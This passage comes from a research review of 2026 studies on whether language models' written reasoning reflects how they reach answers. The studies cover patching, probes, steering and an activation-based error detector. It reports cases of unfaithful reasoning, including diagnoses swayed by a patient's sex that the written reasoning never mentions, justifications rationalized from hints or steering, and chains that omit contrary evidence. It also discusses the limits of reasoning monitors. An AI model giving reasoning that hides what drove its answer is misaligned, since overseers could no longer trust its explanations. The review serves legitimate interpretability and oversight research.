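If patching the steps lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and patching other positions lowers it by 0.2, the index is (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. The index is set to zero if the result is negative or if both drops are tiny.

They interpret values near zero as possible "bypass", in which the model writes out reasoning but reaches its answer another way. On 20 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the index averaged across layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.0065 for phi-4, which is nearly four times as large. For Qwen3-4B, it was zero at every layer. On 20 school mathematics problems, the index ranged from 0 to 0.868 and was exactly zero on five.

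These cases are weaker evidence of bypass than they look, because the models had not written the reasoning. The StrategyQA prompt contained facts, sub-questions and evidence from the dataset. The prompt for the mathematics problems contained a worked solution, and the model was DialoGPT-large, a chatbot model that predates chain-of-thought prompting. A third test, on common misconceptions, also gave values near zero, but the only reasoning text was the phrase "Let's think step by step", so the model had no steps to use.

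The index can also be zero when a model does use the steps. The positions outside the steps include the question, and if patching those does as much harm as patching the steps, the index is zero however large both effects are. As Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out, the model may also have read the steps in lower layers and moved the information elsewhere before the patch. Qwen3-4B scored zero here and 76.9% on the lookup task, so the result depends heavily on the task and the measure. The steps may be unused in the five mathematics problems, but a patch with a predicted answer would be a better test.

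### Information that is present but may not be used

The activations at a written step can also contain more information than the words do. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), using 1,319 school mathematics problems and two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They told each model to reason step by step in one run and to give only the answer in another. They then took the activations at a single token of the written reasoning, put them at the last position of the answer-only prompt, and let the model continue.

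| Share of problems | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with written reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct when told to give only the answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Solved by at least one patch | 99.5% | 99.7% |

With some patches, the model gave the right answer even though its written reasoning had ended in a wrong one. In one problem, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. Llama's written reasoning gave a profit of $120,000. When patched with the activations from the word "increases", Llama reached the correct profit of $70,000.

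The figures in the last row are less impressive than they appear, because a problem counts as solved if any one patch works. The researchers tried patching each reasoning token at about half of the layers, or nearly 3,000 patches for a typical Llama problem. Individual patches worked only about 20% to 35% of the time, depending on the layer. When they replaced the activations in successful Llama patches with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7% of the patches still worked. With so many attempts, random numbers alone would probably solve many of the problems at least once.

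The successful patches often made the model write out steps despite the instruction not to. When a patch led to full written reasoning, the answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when the model gave only an answer. Activations from verbs worked more often than those from the numbers in a calculation (41.8% against 13.2% for Llama). Many patches therefore seem to have led the model to work out the problem anew rather than supplying an answer already in the activations.

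The experiment shows that activations at single tokens can help the model solve the problem in a different run, but not that the model used them in the original run. Where the original answer was wrong, the model evidently didn't use them well enough.

A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), has the same limitation. Mehrafarin and Konstas sorted the activations from each question's reasoning by whether patching them gave the right answer. They combined the two groups into a single direction, a pattern of activations, and turned the answer-only run's activations towards it. Across 25 tasks, Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85% and Qwen's from 52% to 86%, more than either model achieved with written reasoning. But building each question's direction requires its correct answer, and a direction averaged over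 all the questions in a task gave no improvement.

Finding the same information in two runs is even weaker evidence. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke a model's activations into separate features and compared those active when it answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning. Removing the shared features made the answer less likely. But when the overlap between the runs was above average, the chance that removal had an above-average effect rose only from about 50% to 54%.

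### When the test changes how the model computes

On the lookup task, editing the text produced the predicted answer more often than patching did. Across the same steps, only the edit produced the predicted answer for 111 and only the patch did for 14, a gap of 11.4 percentage points. The gap was 20.2 points on two-hop problems and 6.6 points on six-hop problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its written steps, and that the scores it gives are best treated as upper bounds.

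Part of the gap could instead arise because patching understates reliance. An edit changes the name in every layer, whereas a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below. This probably explains only a little of the gap, because patches at layer 4 worked just 1.4 points more often than patches at layer 8. The names are also one to three tokens long, and when the two names differ in length, the patch covers only part of one.

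Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, found a gap in the other direction. At Brown University, they studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, adds three-digit numbers. They put its reasoning into a standard form, which for 111 + 435 includes this line:

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

They then changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model continued with 641, which follows from the edit, or with 541. The model followed the edit only 21.1% of the time. Across five kinds of step, it followed the edit 39.3% of the time on average.

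The model apparently relies on a written number when its copies agree, and uses other information when they don't. When the researchers changed both copies of the intermediate sum 511, the model followed the edit every time. Changing only the last statement of the final total never changed the answer, but changing the last two statements did so 99.2% of the time.

To test this explanation, Kang and colleagues controlled the model's attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on each earlier position. They recorded patterns from 20 other, unedited additions and imposed them on the edited problems. The model followed the edit to the intermediate sum 73.3% of the time. With patterns recorded from edited additions, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so imposing a pattern alone doesn't explain the rise. Patches in layers 5 to 19 also had more effect than changing the number in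 the text. This would make sense if the model detects the mismatch in its early layers and shifts its attention away from the altered number.

A model may therefore use a step in an ordinary run but stop using it once someone alters it. In that case, a text edit understates how much the model relied on the step. The result differs from the lookup task's, perhaps because the model has other ways to get the answer here. GPT-OSS-20B can probably add three-digit numbers without writing anything, and the text still contains the unedited copy of the sum.

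Imposing attention patterns is also an intervention, and can itself disrupt the computation. For the first statement of the final total, it made the model follow the edit less often, even when the patterns came from unedited additions. The effect was also less clear at most other steps than at the intermediate sum. There is good evidence that testing changes the computation at the intermediate sum in this model, but the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

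What the model wrote after an edit supports the same conclusion. The researchers let it continue freely and labelled 60 continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and followed it to a wrong total in 3.3%. In another 10%, it added a compensating step that brought the sum back to the right total. In the remaining 13.3%, it carried the error through the calculation but still stated the correct total, so the written calculation can't be how it got its answer.

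### Early layers, small models and invented tasks

None of the controls in the lookup study rules out this kind of reaction to the test. They also leave open how much the patches differ from text edits. In the lowest layers, the activations at a name represent little more than the name itself, so patching them is close to swapping the word. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore base their main result on layer 8 rather than layer 4, but they acknowledge that early patches partly overlap with word swaps. The effect had disappeared by layer 20 of 36. The overlap is mainly a problem for the claim that patching reveals a deeper kind of reliance than editing does. It matters less for deciding whether a step is load-bearing, because a model that reads a written name back is still using it.

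The effect of model size is also uncertain. The rate for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% however many hops a problem had, while the rate for Qwen3-1.7B fell from 68.4% at two hops to 29.7% at six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the smaller model's written steps stop contributing to its answer as problems get harder. But after a patch to an early step, the model must complete all the remaining lookups correctly to reach the predicted answer, so a weak model may use the patched step and still get a later lookup wrong. The success rate of text edits also fell by at least 28 points over the same range, which fits this explanation. Results from two small models in one family are also weak evidence about much larger models.

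Lookup problems are artificial as well, and they give the model few other ways to reach the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) used a related method on a more realistic task. Qwen3-8B had to diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records, in cases where it had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without reasoning first. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never gave either as a reason.

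To find out how the patient's sex influenced the answer, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without seeing the patient's sex and found the earliest point at which its preferred diagnosis stopped changing. They then added the patient's sex to the record, kept the reasoning and its activations up to that point unchanged, and recomputed only the diagnosis. If the model combined the patient's sex with the finished reasoning only when it produced the diagnosis, the diagnosis should have shifted about as much as it did in ordinary runs. The shift was only about 7% as large for the diagnosis and about 14% as large for the thyroxine field.

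Most of the influence therefore passed through the reasoning, even though the text didn't mention it. Because the experiment held the words and their activations fixed together, we can't tell which of them carried the influence. Either way, written reasoning can be essential to an answer and still omit something that helped determine it.

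## When the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

A model has processed the whole question before it starts to write about Charlie. Its activations may already contain the answer "he qualifies" before it has written his age or the benefits rule. Early commitment means that an investigator can read the final answer from the activations before the model has written the steps that are supposed to produce it. Several groups looked for it in 2026, mostly with probes.

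### How a probe reads an answer

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some piece of information from activations. To build one for benefits cases, an investigator runs the model on many questions and saves the activations at one position, such as the last token before the reasoning starts. The investigator labels each set of activations with the answer the model went on to give, right or wrong. The simplest probe then takes the average activations of the "yes" runs and subtracts the average of the "no" runs:

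w = μ_yes − μ_no

Training produces a direction, w. The more closely the activations for a new question align with w, the higher the probe's score, and a high score predicts "yes". The investigator tests the probe on questions left out of the training set and often reports the result as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" run scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" run. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

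A flexible probe can score well by memorizing its training examples, so a good score does not show that the information was easy to find in the activations. Nor does it show that the model uses the information, because researchers train the probe after the model is finished and the model's output does not depend on the probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) discusses both of these common misreadings and describes an experiment in which removing properties that probes could read accurately did not always reduce the model's performance much.

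*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) provides a recent example from addition. Probes could read the carried digits from the activations of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, but the best attempt to swap a carry inside the model produced the predicted sum in only 12.5% of test pairs. The model may not use the carries in the form the probes read, or the swaps may have been made in the wrong place.

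### Easy recall questions and hard multi-step ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 671B and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in each chain, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- **Probe.** A classifier reads the activations up to that point.
- **Forced answer.** The researchers cut the chain and make the model answer immediately.
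- **Text reader.** Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the chain so far and names the answer it seems to be heading for, or abstains.

All the questions had four options. Those from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions from 57 subjects, mostly require recall, while those from GPQA-Diamond require several steps of reasoning in graduate-level biology, chemistry or physics.

A probe that read one token at a time was right only 32% of the time on MMLU, so Boppana and colleagues used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far. For DeepSeek-R1, it was right 88% of the time on MMLU, averaged over all positions, and 68% on GPQA.

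On MMLU, the accuracy curves for the probe and the forced answer start high and rise little. The text reader's curve starts far below them and rises steeply until it catches up. On GPQA, all three curves start low and rise gradually. The table shows the average difference in slope between the text reader's curve and each of the others. A value near zero means the two curves rise at about the same rate.

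| Model and questions | Probe and text reader | Forced answer and text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on MMLU "performative", because the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer that the probe can already read. They call the reasoning on GPQA genuine. The contrast is sharp for DeepSeek-R1 and much weaker for GPT-OSS. The measure also does not capture a constant lead of the probe over the text reader. If the probe were always 20 points ahead, the difference in slope would be zero.

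If the answer is settled early, one can stop the model and use the probe's prediction. Boppana and colleagues report that this saves up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. The trade-off between tokens and accuracy depends on how confident the probe must be before the model is stopped. With DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA saved 50%. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy.

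"Theater" is a strong word for these results. The text reader was instructed not to solve the question and to abstain unless the text leaned towards an option, so it was bound to score badly while the model was still going through the options. Its low score shows that the text did not yet lean towards an answer, not that it expressed doubts the model didn't have. Expressions of doubt were tied to the probe's confidence. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step to the last. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations and corrections were less than half as frequent in those responses as in the rest (0.020 per step against 0.045).

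The probe's prediction can also change after it reaches high confidence. In a question about printing part of a list in Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an option that would have been right in Python 2. The model then identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. The probe had read the model's best guess at that point, which is less firm than "commitment" suggests.

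### Is the probe reading the model's answer?

On easy questions, the model's answer is usually correct, so a probe could score well by detecting the correct option instead of the one the model will choose. To rule out the possibility that the probe was solving the questions itself, Boppana and colleagues trained one on random labels, and it did no better than chance. That control is weak, because no probe could predict random labels for questions outside its training set.

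Questions the model gets wrong are a better test. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, applied the same kind of probe to Qwen3-8B, a smaller reasoning model, on MMLU questions. On the 102 questions the model answered incorrectly, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. The probe was also accurate before the model had mentioned any option by letter.

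In another setting, Han and colleagues found that a probe may pick up the word the model is about to write. They gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and read the activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to predict the final answer from the same activations, was right 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected from guessing. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differ between the two settings, so the reason for the opposite results is unknown. To show early commitment, an investigator should therefore test for both the upcoming candidate and the final answer at the same position.

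### Steps written after the answer has settled

An answer can also settle partway through a chain. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning, using only problems that the model got wrong without reasoning. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the chain in Gemma 4 26B and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B. In these tests, its position depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the problems.

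Before the boundary, models often favored one or more other answers with some confidence and then dropped them, so the early steps evidently affected the answer. Scalena and colleagues call the later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning they have little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they randomly changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's chains for AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, and forced the model to answer again. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

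| Numbers changed | In the steps up to the boundary | In the later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is biased towards their conclusion, because they deleted the later steps when corrupting the earlier ones but left the earlier steps intact when corrupting the later ones. Even so, corrupting half the numbers in the later steps changed the answer 28% of the time, so the answer still depended partly on those steps.

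Many of the later steps are checks, which can be useful even when they find no error and leave the answer unchanged. We would have to count how often a model's checks catch the error in chains where the settled answer is wrong to find out whether they are useful.

### Changing the settled answer from inside

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether the early answer influences the final one. They gave five small chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from premises about an ordering, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible.

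They trained difference-of-means probes on the last token before the reasoning. They also took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC before reasoning | Answer changed with an ellipsis | Answer changed with misleading reasoning |
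|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Ordering logic | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

On the anachronisms task, the probes could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model wrote anything, and the models rarely needed the reasoning. Yet misleading reasoning changed most of their answers. A model can therefore settle on an answer early and still rely on the written reasoning when it responds.

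The probe and the ellipsis test sometimes disagree. For Gemma 2 9B on sport, the probe's AUC was 0.96, but removing the reasoning changed 52% of the answers. The probes did worst on ordering logic, which Cox and colleagues take as a sign that the models work out the answer while writing. But two of the Qwen models never changed an answer on that task when the reasoning was removed. The simple probe may have missed an answer that was present, or the models may have worked it out just before answering.

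Cox and colleagues then steered the models. While a model was writing, they added a multiple of the probe's direction to its activations x at every position:

x̃ = x + αw

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". For comparison, the researchers added equally large pushes in random directions at right angles to w. For every model and task, steering along w changed the answer more often than the random pushes did, most clearly in the two largest models. Strong random pushes also changed up to about half the answers, as expected if they made the model guess.

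After a successful push, the models wrote text such as this:

- Asked whether it is plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw, a model steered towards "yes" wrote that Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation: the conclusion follows, but from a false premise.
- Given that limes are the cheapest fruit at a stand, a model steered towards "no" repeated this fact and then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest. This is non-entailment: the premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow.

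Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows intact reasoning ability, because the model has to select a falsehood that supports the answer. But in a random sample of 200 steered responses, a language model judge labelled only 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. It found both a false premise and an invalid conclusion in 108, which looks more like general damage. When the same judge labelled the sample again, 81.5% of the labels stayed the same.

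Another problem is that the push continued through the tokens of the final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly rather than through an earlier commitment, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. A similar difficulty applies to *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, a 2026 study that removed the direction for the answer token from a model's activations. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases. The effect peaked in the late layers, where such a direction feeds almost straight into the output.

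Results for reasoning models vary. Cox and colleagues could change almost no answers in GPT-OSS-20B, even on anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success steering a different choice, whether to call an external tool. In two other reasoning models, probes predicted this choice with an AUC above 0.9 before the first word of reasoning. The strongest steering reversed between 11% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model, the test and the direction of steering. In one case, a user asked to hear a song, but the only tool available set the volume. The model explained that it could not play music, but when steered, it wrote reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100.

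### Answers that come from a hint

None of these experiments shows where an early answer comes from. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied cases where the source was a hint. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an earlier reply falsely attributed to the model, or a tag marking the "correct choice". They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway, and resistant if it kept its original answer despite the hint. For the expert and tag hints, they excluded responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint.

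Before the model had written anything, a probe could tell motivated responses from the other two kinds with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82. Mirtaheri and Belkin also compared how well probes and GPT-5-nano, a small language model, could tell motivated from aligned responses, which end in the same answer. GPT-5-nano read the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. A probe applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, and one applied at the end did better.

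The probes had an advantage over GPT-5-nano because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while it had only instructions. It is also unclear what the probes detect. In aligned cases the hint usually points to the right option, because the model would have chosen that option unaided, but in motivated cases it more often points to a wrong one. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the hinted option is plausible. Mirtaheri and Belkin note that the model may process correct and misleading hints differently. They did not test whether the features their probes use influence the answer.

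Another of their probes identified which option the hint suggested. When Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with an expert's suggestion as the hint, this probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, about as often as chance in the middle, and 95% of the time at the end. The model may return to the hint as it prepares to answer. But the probe could also identify the hinted option at the end when the model had not followed the hint, so this result does not show that the hint determined the answer.

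### A guess can come before its proof

Settling on an answer before writing the reasoning is no evidence that the reasoning is logically insufficient. Mathematicians often guess a theorem long before they can prove it, and we still judge the proof by its premises and steps. Lean can check it without any record of when its author first believed the result. Similarly, suppose a probe reads "qualifies" before the model has written a word about Charlie. If the model then states his age, his household and the benefits rule, those steps still entail the answer.

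The comparison with mathematicians is imperfect because a mathematician who can't find a proof may give up the guess, while a model may write a justification for whatever answer it has settled on. An argument that merely looks good is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is correct. If a model writes a persuasive chain of reasoning for 95% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones, a persuasive chain raises the odds that the answer is correct by a factor of only about 1.06 (95/90). If a strict check passes 60% of the chains for correct answers and 3% of those for wrong ones, passing it raises the odds by a factor of 20.

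A strict check would also reject both kinds of steered argument, and it would not require knowing that anyone had steered the model. The Messi argument fails because a premise is false, and the lime argument fails because its conclusion contradicts its premises.

The order matters more when an argument is reasonable but not deductive. In the earlier example, the council's register lists Charlie at Bob's address, but a letter shows that he moved out. A model that has settled on "qualifies" might cite the register and leave out the letter. Every sentence it writes would be true and together they would reasonably support the conclusion, but the omission would make the argument misleading. The reader therefore has to search the record for contrary evidence, whatever the chain contains.

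Early commitment shows that the chain may not explain why the model gave its answer. The chain may still explain it, because the early answer could have come from the same facts that the model later wrote down. In Charlie's case, the model could have subtracted 2005 from 2023 in its activations, applied the rule, and then put the same calculation into words. An investigator can check this by changing the birth year in the question, or removing the caseworker's note, and reading the early answer again. If the early answer depends on the note and not on the birth year, it did not come from the model's argument about Charlie's age, even though that argument may be valid.

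## Detecting a faulty step from the computation that produced it

Probes can often predict a model's answer from its activations before the model writes it, so researchers have also searched activations for signs that a step is wrong. Such a detector would not require translating the reasoning into a formal language, and it could flag a mistake while the model was still writing. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) at Meta built one called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which examines how the parts of a model influence one another.

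### From activations to an attribution graph

Each layer has a part, called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), that processes each position separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model Zhao and colleagues studied, each MLP turns one list of 4,096 numbers into another. Individual numbers in these lists rarely have a clear meaning.

A transcoder is a small network that learns to imitate an MLP using more readable numbers, called features. Each transcoder in CRV has 131,072 features but keeps only the 128 most active at any position and sets the rest to zero. Because so few are active, a researcher can look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label such as "multiplication". Zhao and colleagues trained one transcoder for every layer and replaced the MLPs with them.

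CRV then maps how the active features affect one another on a particular input. The nodes of this attribution graph are the tokens of the text, the active features and the likeliest next tokens. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains how to calculate the links. The method freezes the attention patterns and the other nonlinear parts at the values they took on this input. Only multiplication by constants and addition remain, so the contribution of a source s to a target t is a simple product:

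A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source, and w(s → t) is the strength of its direct effect on the target. If the multiplication feature has an activation of 6 and its effect on the next token "Multiply" has a strength of 0.5, it adds 3 to that token's score. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can't show why the model attended to one number rather than another, and a mistake may have begun there.

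CRV traces a graph at the last token of each step and keeps the parts that carry most of the influence on the output, typically 80%. It then reduces the graph to a list of statistics:

- overall figures, such as the number of active features and the probability of the likeliest next token
- figures about the nodes, such as how strongly the features are active and in which layers
- figures about the shape of the graph, such as how densely it is connected and how long the shortest path from the text to the output is

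A classifier built from many small decision trees uses these statistics to predict whether the step is correct. The statistics leave out what the features mean, so a multiplication feature that is active at the wrong moment counts only as one more active feature.

All of this describes a substitute for the model, because a transcoder only approximates the MLP it replaces. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to add back whatever the transcoder missed. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that input, but the added part is unreadable. Zhao and colleagues describe sending the whole computation through the transcoders, though their statistics also include the influence of "error" nodes. Good transcoders can come close to the original. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a substitute for a model with 0.6 billion parameters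 predicted the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Training the transcoders took 32 high-end processors, and every step needs its own graph. Zhao and colleagues therefore present CRV as a tool for studying errors, not for routinely checking reasoning.

### Results on three kinds of problem

The researchers had Llama evaluate Boolean expressions (combinations of "true" and "false") and arithmetic expressions, and solve school mathematics problems from a set called GSM8K. They measured detection by AUROC (also called AUC), which here is the chance that a faulty step gets a higher error score than a correct one. On their scale, guessing gives 50.

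| Classifier trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |
| Best other method | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |

When trained and tested on the same kind of problem, CRV beat every other method, by about 17 points on Boolean expressions, 16 on arithmetic and 8 on GSM8K. The Boolean result is less certain, because only about 50 steps in that test set were faulty.

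The comparison may also make CRV look better than it is, because the probes among the other methods were a weak baseline. They scored only 53 to 56, and on Boolean expressions and GSM8K they worked best on the token embeddings, which the model produces before its first layer runs.

Zhao and colleagues' name for their statistics, "structural fingerprints", also overstates the importance of structure. Leaving out the statistics about the graph's shape lowered the arithmetic score from 92.47 to 90.89. Leaving out those about the nodes lowered it to 88.31, so the activity of the features mattered more than how they were connected.

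CRV traces the graph at the last token of a step, when the model has already written any mistake and is predicting what comes next, so it examines more than the computation that produced the step. When the researchers traced the graph just before the step instead, the score fell to 85.95 on arithmetic and 68.66 on Boolean expressions but hardly changed on GSM8K. Much of the signal was therefore present before the model wrote the step. The error may already have been under way, or the classifier may have been detecting situations in which mistakes are common.

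The signs of error differ greatly between kinds of problem. A classifier trained on Boolean expressions scored 44.37 on GSM8K, so it ranked faulty steps below correct ones more often than not. Training on all three kinds together mostly solves this but requires labelled examples of each. Mehrafarin and Konstas found a similar limit for probes that predict whether patching in activations from a reasoning step will produce the right answer. Probes for Llama that were trained on arithmetic tasks reached an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60 on other types of task (0.5 is chance).

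Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, built two versions of a detector for the first faulty step. One version receives labels for the correct steps in the chain it is judging, so it is useful only for research. It kept working on new models and datasets. The other was trained to imitate it using only activations, and its performance dropped sharply on new data. Errors may therefore stand out from the correct steps around them, but that doesn't help someone who doesn't know which steps are correct.

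### Correcting two errors from inside

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the features they had identified affect the model's reasoning. In one case, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 to get 98, and ended with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the researchers found a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they ran the model again with this feature set to zero at that point, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct.

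In the other case, the expression was −(5 + (4 × 9)). Llama reached 41 inside the brackets, but then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and answered −41.

These cases show that the features can influence which operation the model writes next. Zhao and colleagues make the stronger claim that CRV's signatures are "causally implicated" in errors, but they chose the features by their meaning, which the classifier does not use. Suppressing multiplication in the last layer might also stop the model from multiplying when multiplication is correct. To show that the intervention repairs errors, researchers would have to apply it to many steps, including correct ones, and count how often it helps and how often it harms.

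### What happens when errors are rare

AUROC compares one faulty step with one correct step, but in practice correct steps are far more common. To catch 95% of the faulty arithmetic steps, CRV also has to flag 37.09% of the correct ones. Suppose that 1% of steps are faulty. Among 100,000 steps:

- 1,000 are faulty, and CRV flags 950 of them.
- 99,000 are correct, and CRV flags about 36,719 of them.
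- Of the 37,669 flagged steps, 950 are faulty, which is about 2.5%.

In general, if r is the share of steps that are faulty, c the share of faulty steps caught and f the share of correct steps flagged, then

share of flags that are real errors = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

The table applies this formula to the error rates in Zhao and colleagues' own datasets, again with 95% of faulty steps caught.

| Problems | Faulty steps | Correct steps flagged | Flags that are real errors |
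|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 79.17% | about 0.2% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 37.09% | about 3.0% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 79.61% | about 7.8% |

On GSM8K, someone who reviewed only the flagged steps would still read about 81% of all steps. On arithmetic, the flags save more work, but 97 out of 100 are false alarms. If false alarms were independent, a correct ten-step arithmetic chain would have about a 99% chance of getting at least one flag. For half the arithmetic flags to be real errors, CRV would have to flag no more than about 1.2% of correct steps.

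A stricter threshold gives more reliable flags but misses more errors. On arithmetic, about 29% of CRV's flags are right, compared with 1.2% of random flags, when averaged over all thresholds with each weighted by the additional errors it catches. CRV could therefore help a reviewer decide which steps to read first, but it can't show that the remaining steps are sound.

The error rates also depend on how the researchers made the datasets. For Boolean and arithmetic problems, they kept a label only if a program and a language model agreed on it, which probably removed many ambiguous errors. Errors that are rare per step can still lead to many wrong answers. On arithmetic expressions with ten operators, Llama got only 52.8% of final answers right.

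Finding the first error in a whole solution is harder. In *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026) compared four detectors that need little compute on solutions in which human experts had marked the first wrong step. A detector succeeded on a flawed solution if its first flag was on that step, and on a correct solution if it raised no flag. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, which is low if either rate is low. The detectors scored between 0.18 and 0.33 out of 1. Adding a measure of how strong each attention link is compared with its neighbours raised the best score only to 0.35.

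### A correct step is not the same as a valid step

In Llama's first mistake above, the faulty step was "7 × 14 = 98". The equation is true, but Zhao and colleagues label the step incorrect because multiplying at that point changes the value of the original expression. A solver given only the equation would accept it, and would find the problem when the model concluded that the expression equals 105.

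A step is valid if the premises and earlier steps entail it, but a step can be true without being valid. Suppose Charlie was born in 2005, and a model writes that he lives with Bob and is therefore at most 18 in 2023. The conclusion about his age is true, but it does not follow from where he lives. A detector of incorrect statements would ideally accept this conclusion, while a check of entailment would reject it. If the model instead misreads his birth year as 1995 and concludes that he is at most 28, the step follows from what the model wrote but rests on a false premise.

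CRV's labels don't exactly match either property. For Boolean and arithmetic problems, the researchers asked Llama after each step what the expression had become. A program then checked whether the new expression had the same value as the original. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong simplification sometimes passes this test. This is especially likely for Boolean expressions, which have only two possible values.

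For GSM8K, the only labels came from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which was given the correct final answer. The researchers instructed it to assess arithmetic, choice of operation and consistency with earlier steps all at once, and to count remarks such as "Let's solve this step by step" as correct. They compared this judge with human annotators on about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps, with faulty steps overrepresented. The judge matched the human consensus on 84.1% of them, but agreement was only fair after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect).

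Most disagreements concerned steps that came after an earlier mistake. In one example, Llama dropped a pair of brackets from a Boolean expression, then evaluated the altered expression correctly and reached the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues avoided having to judge such steps by discarding everything after the first error in each chain. The classifier therefore never learned from steps that validly build on a mistake. Someone using it on a new chain would not know where the first error was, and would have to apply it to such steps too.

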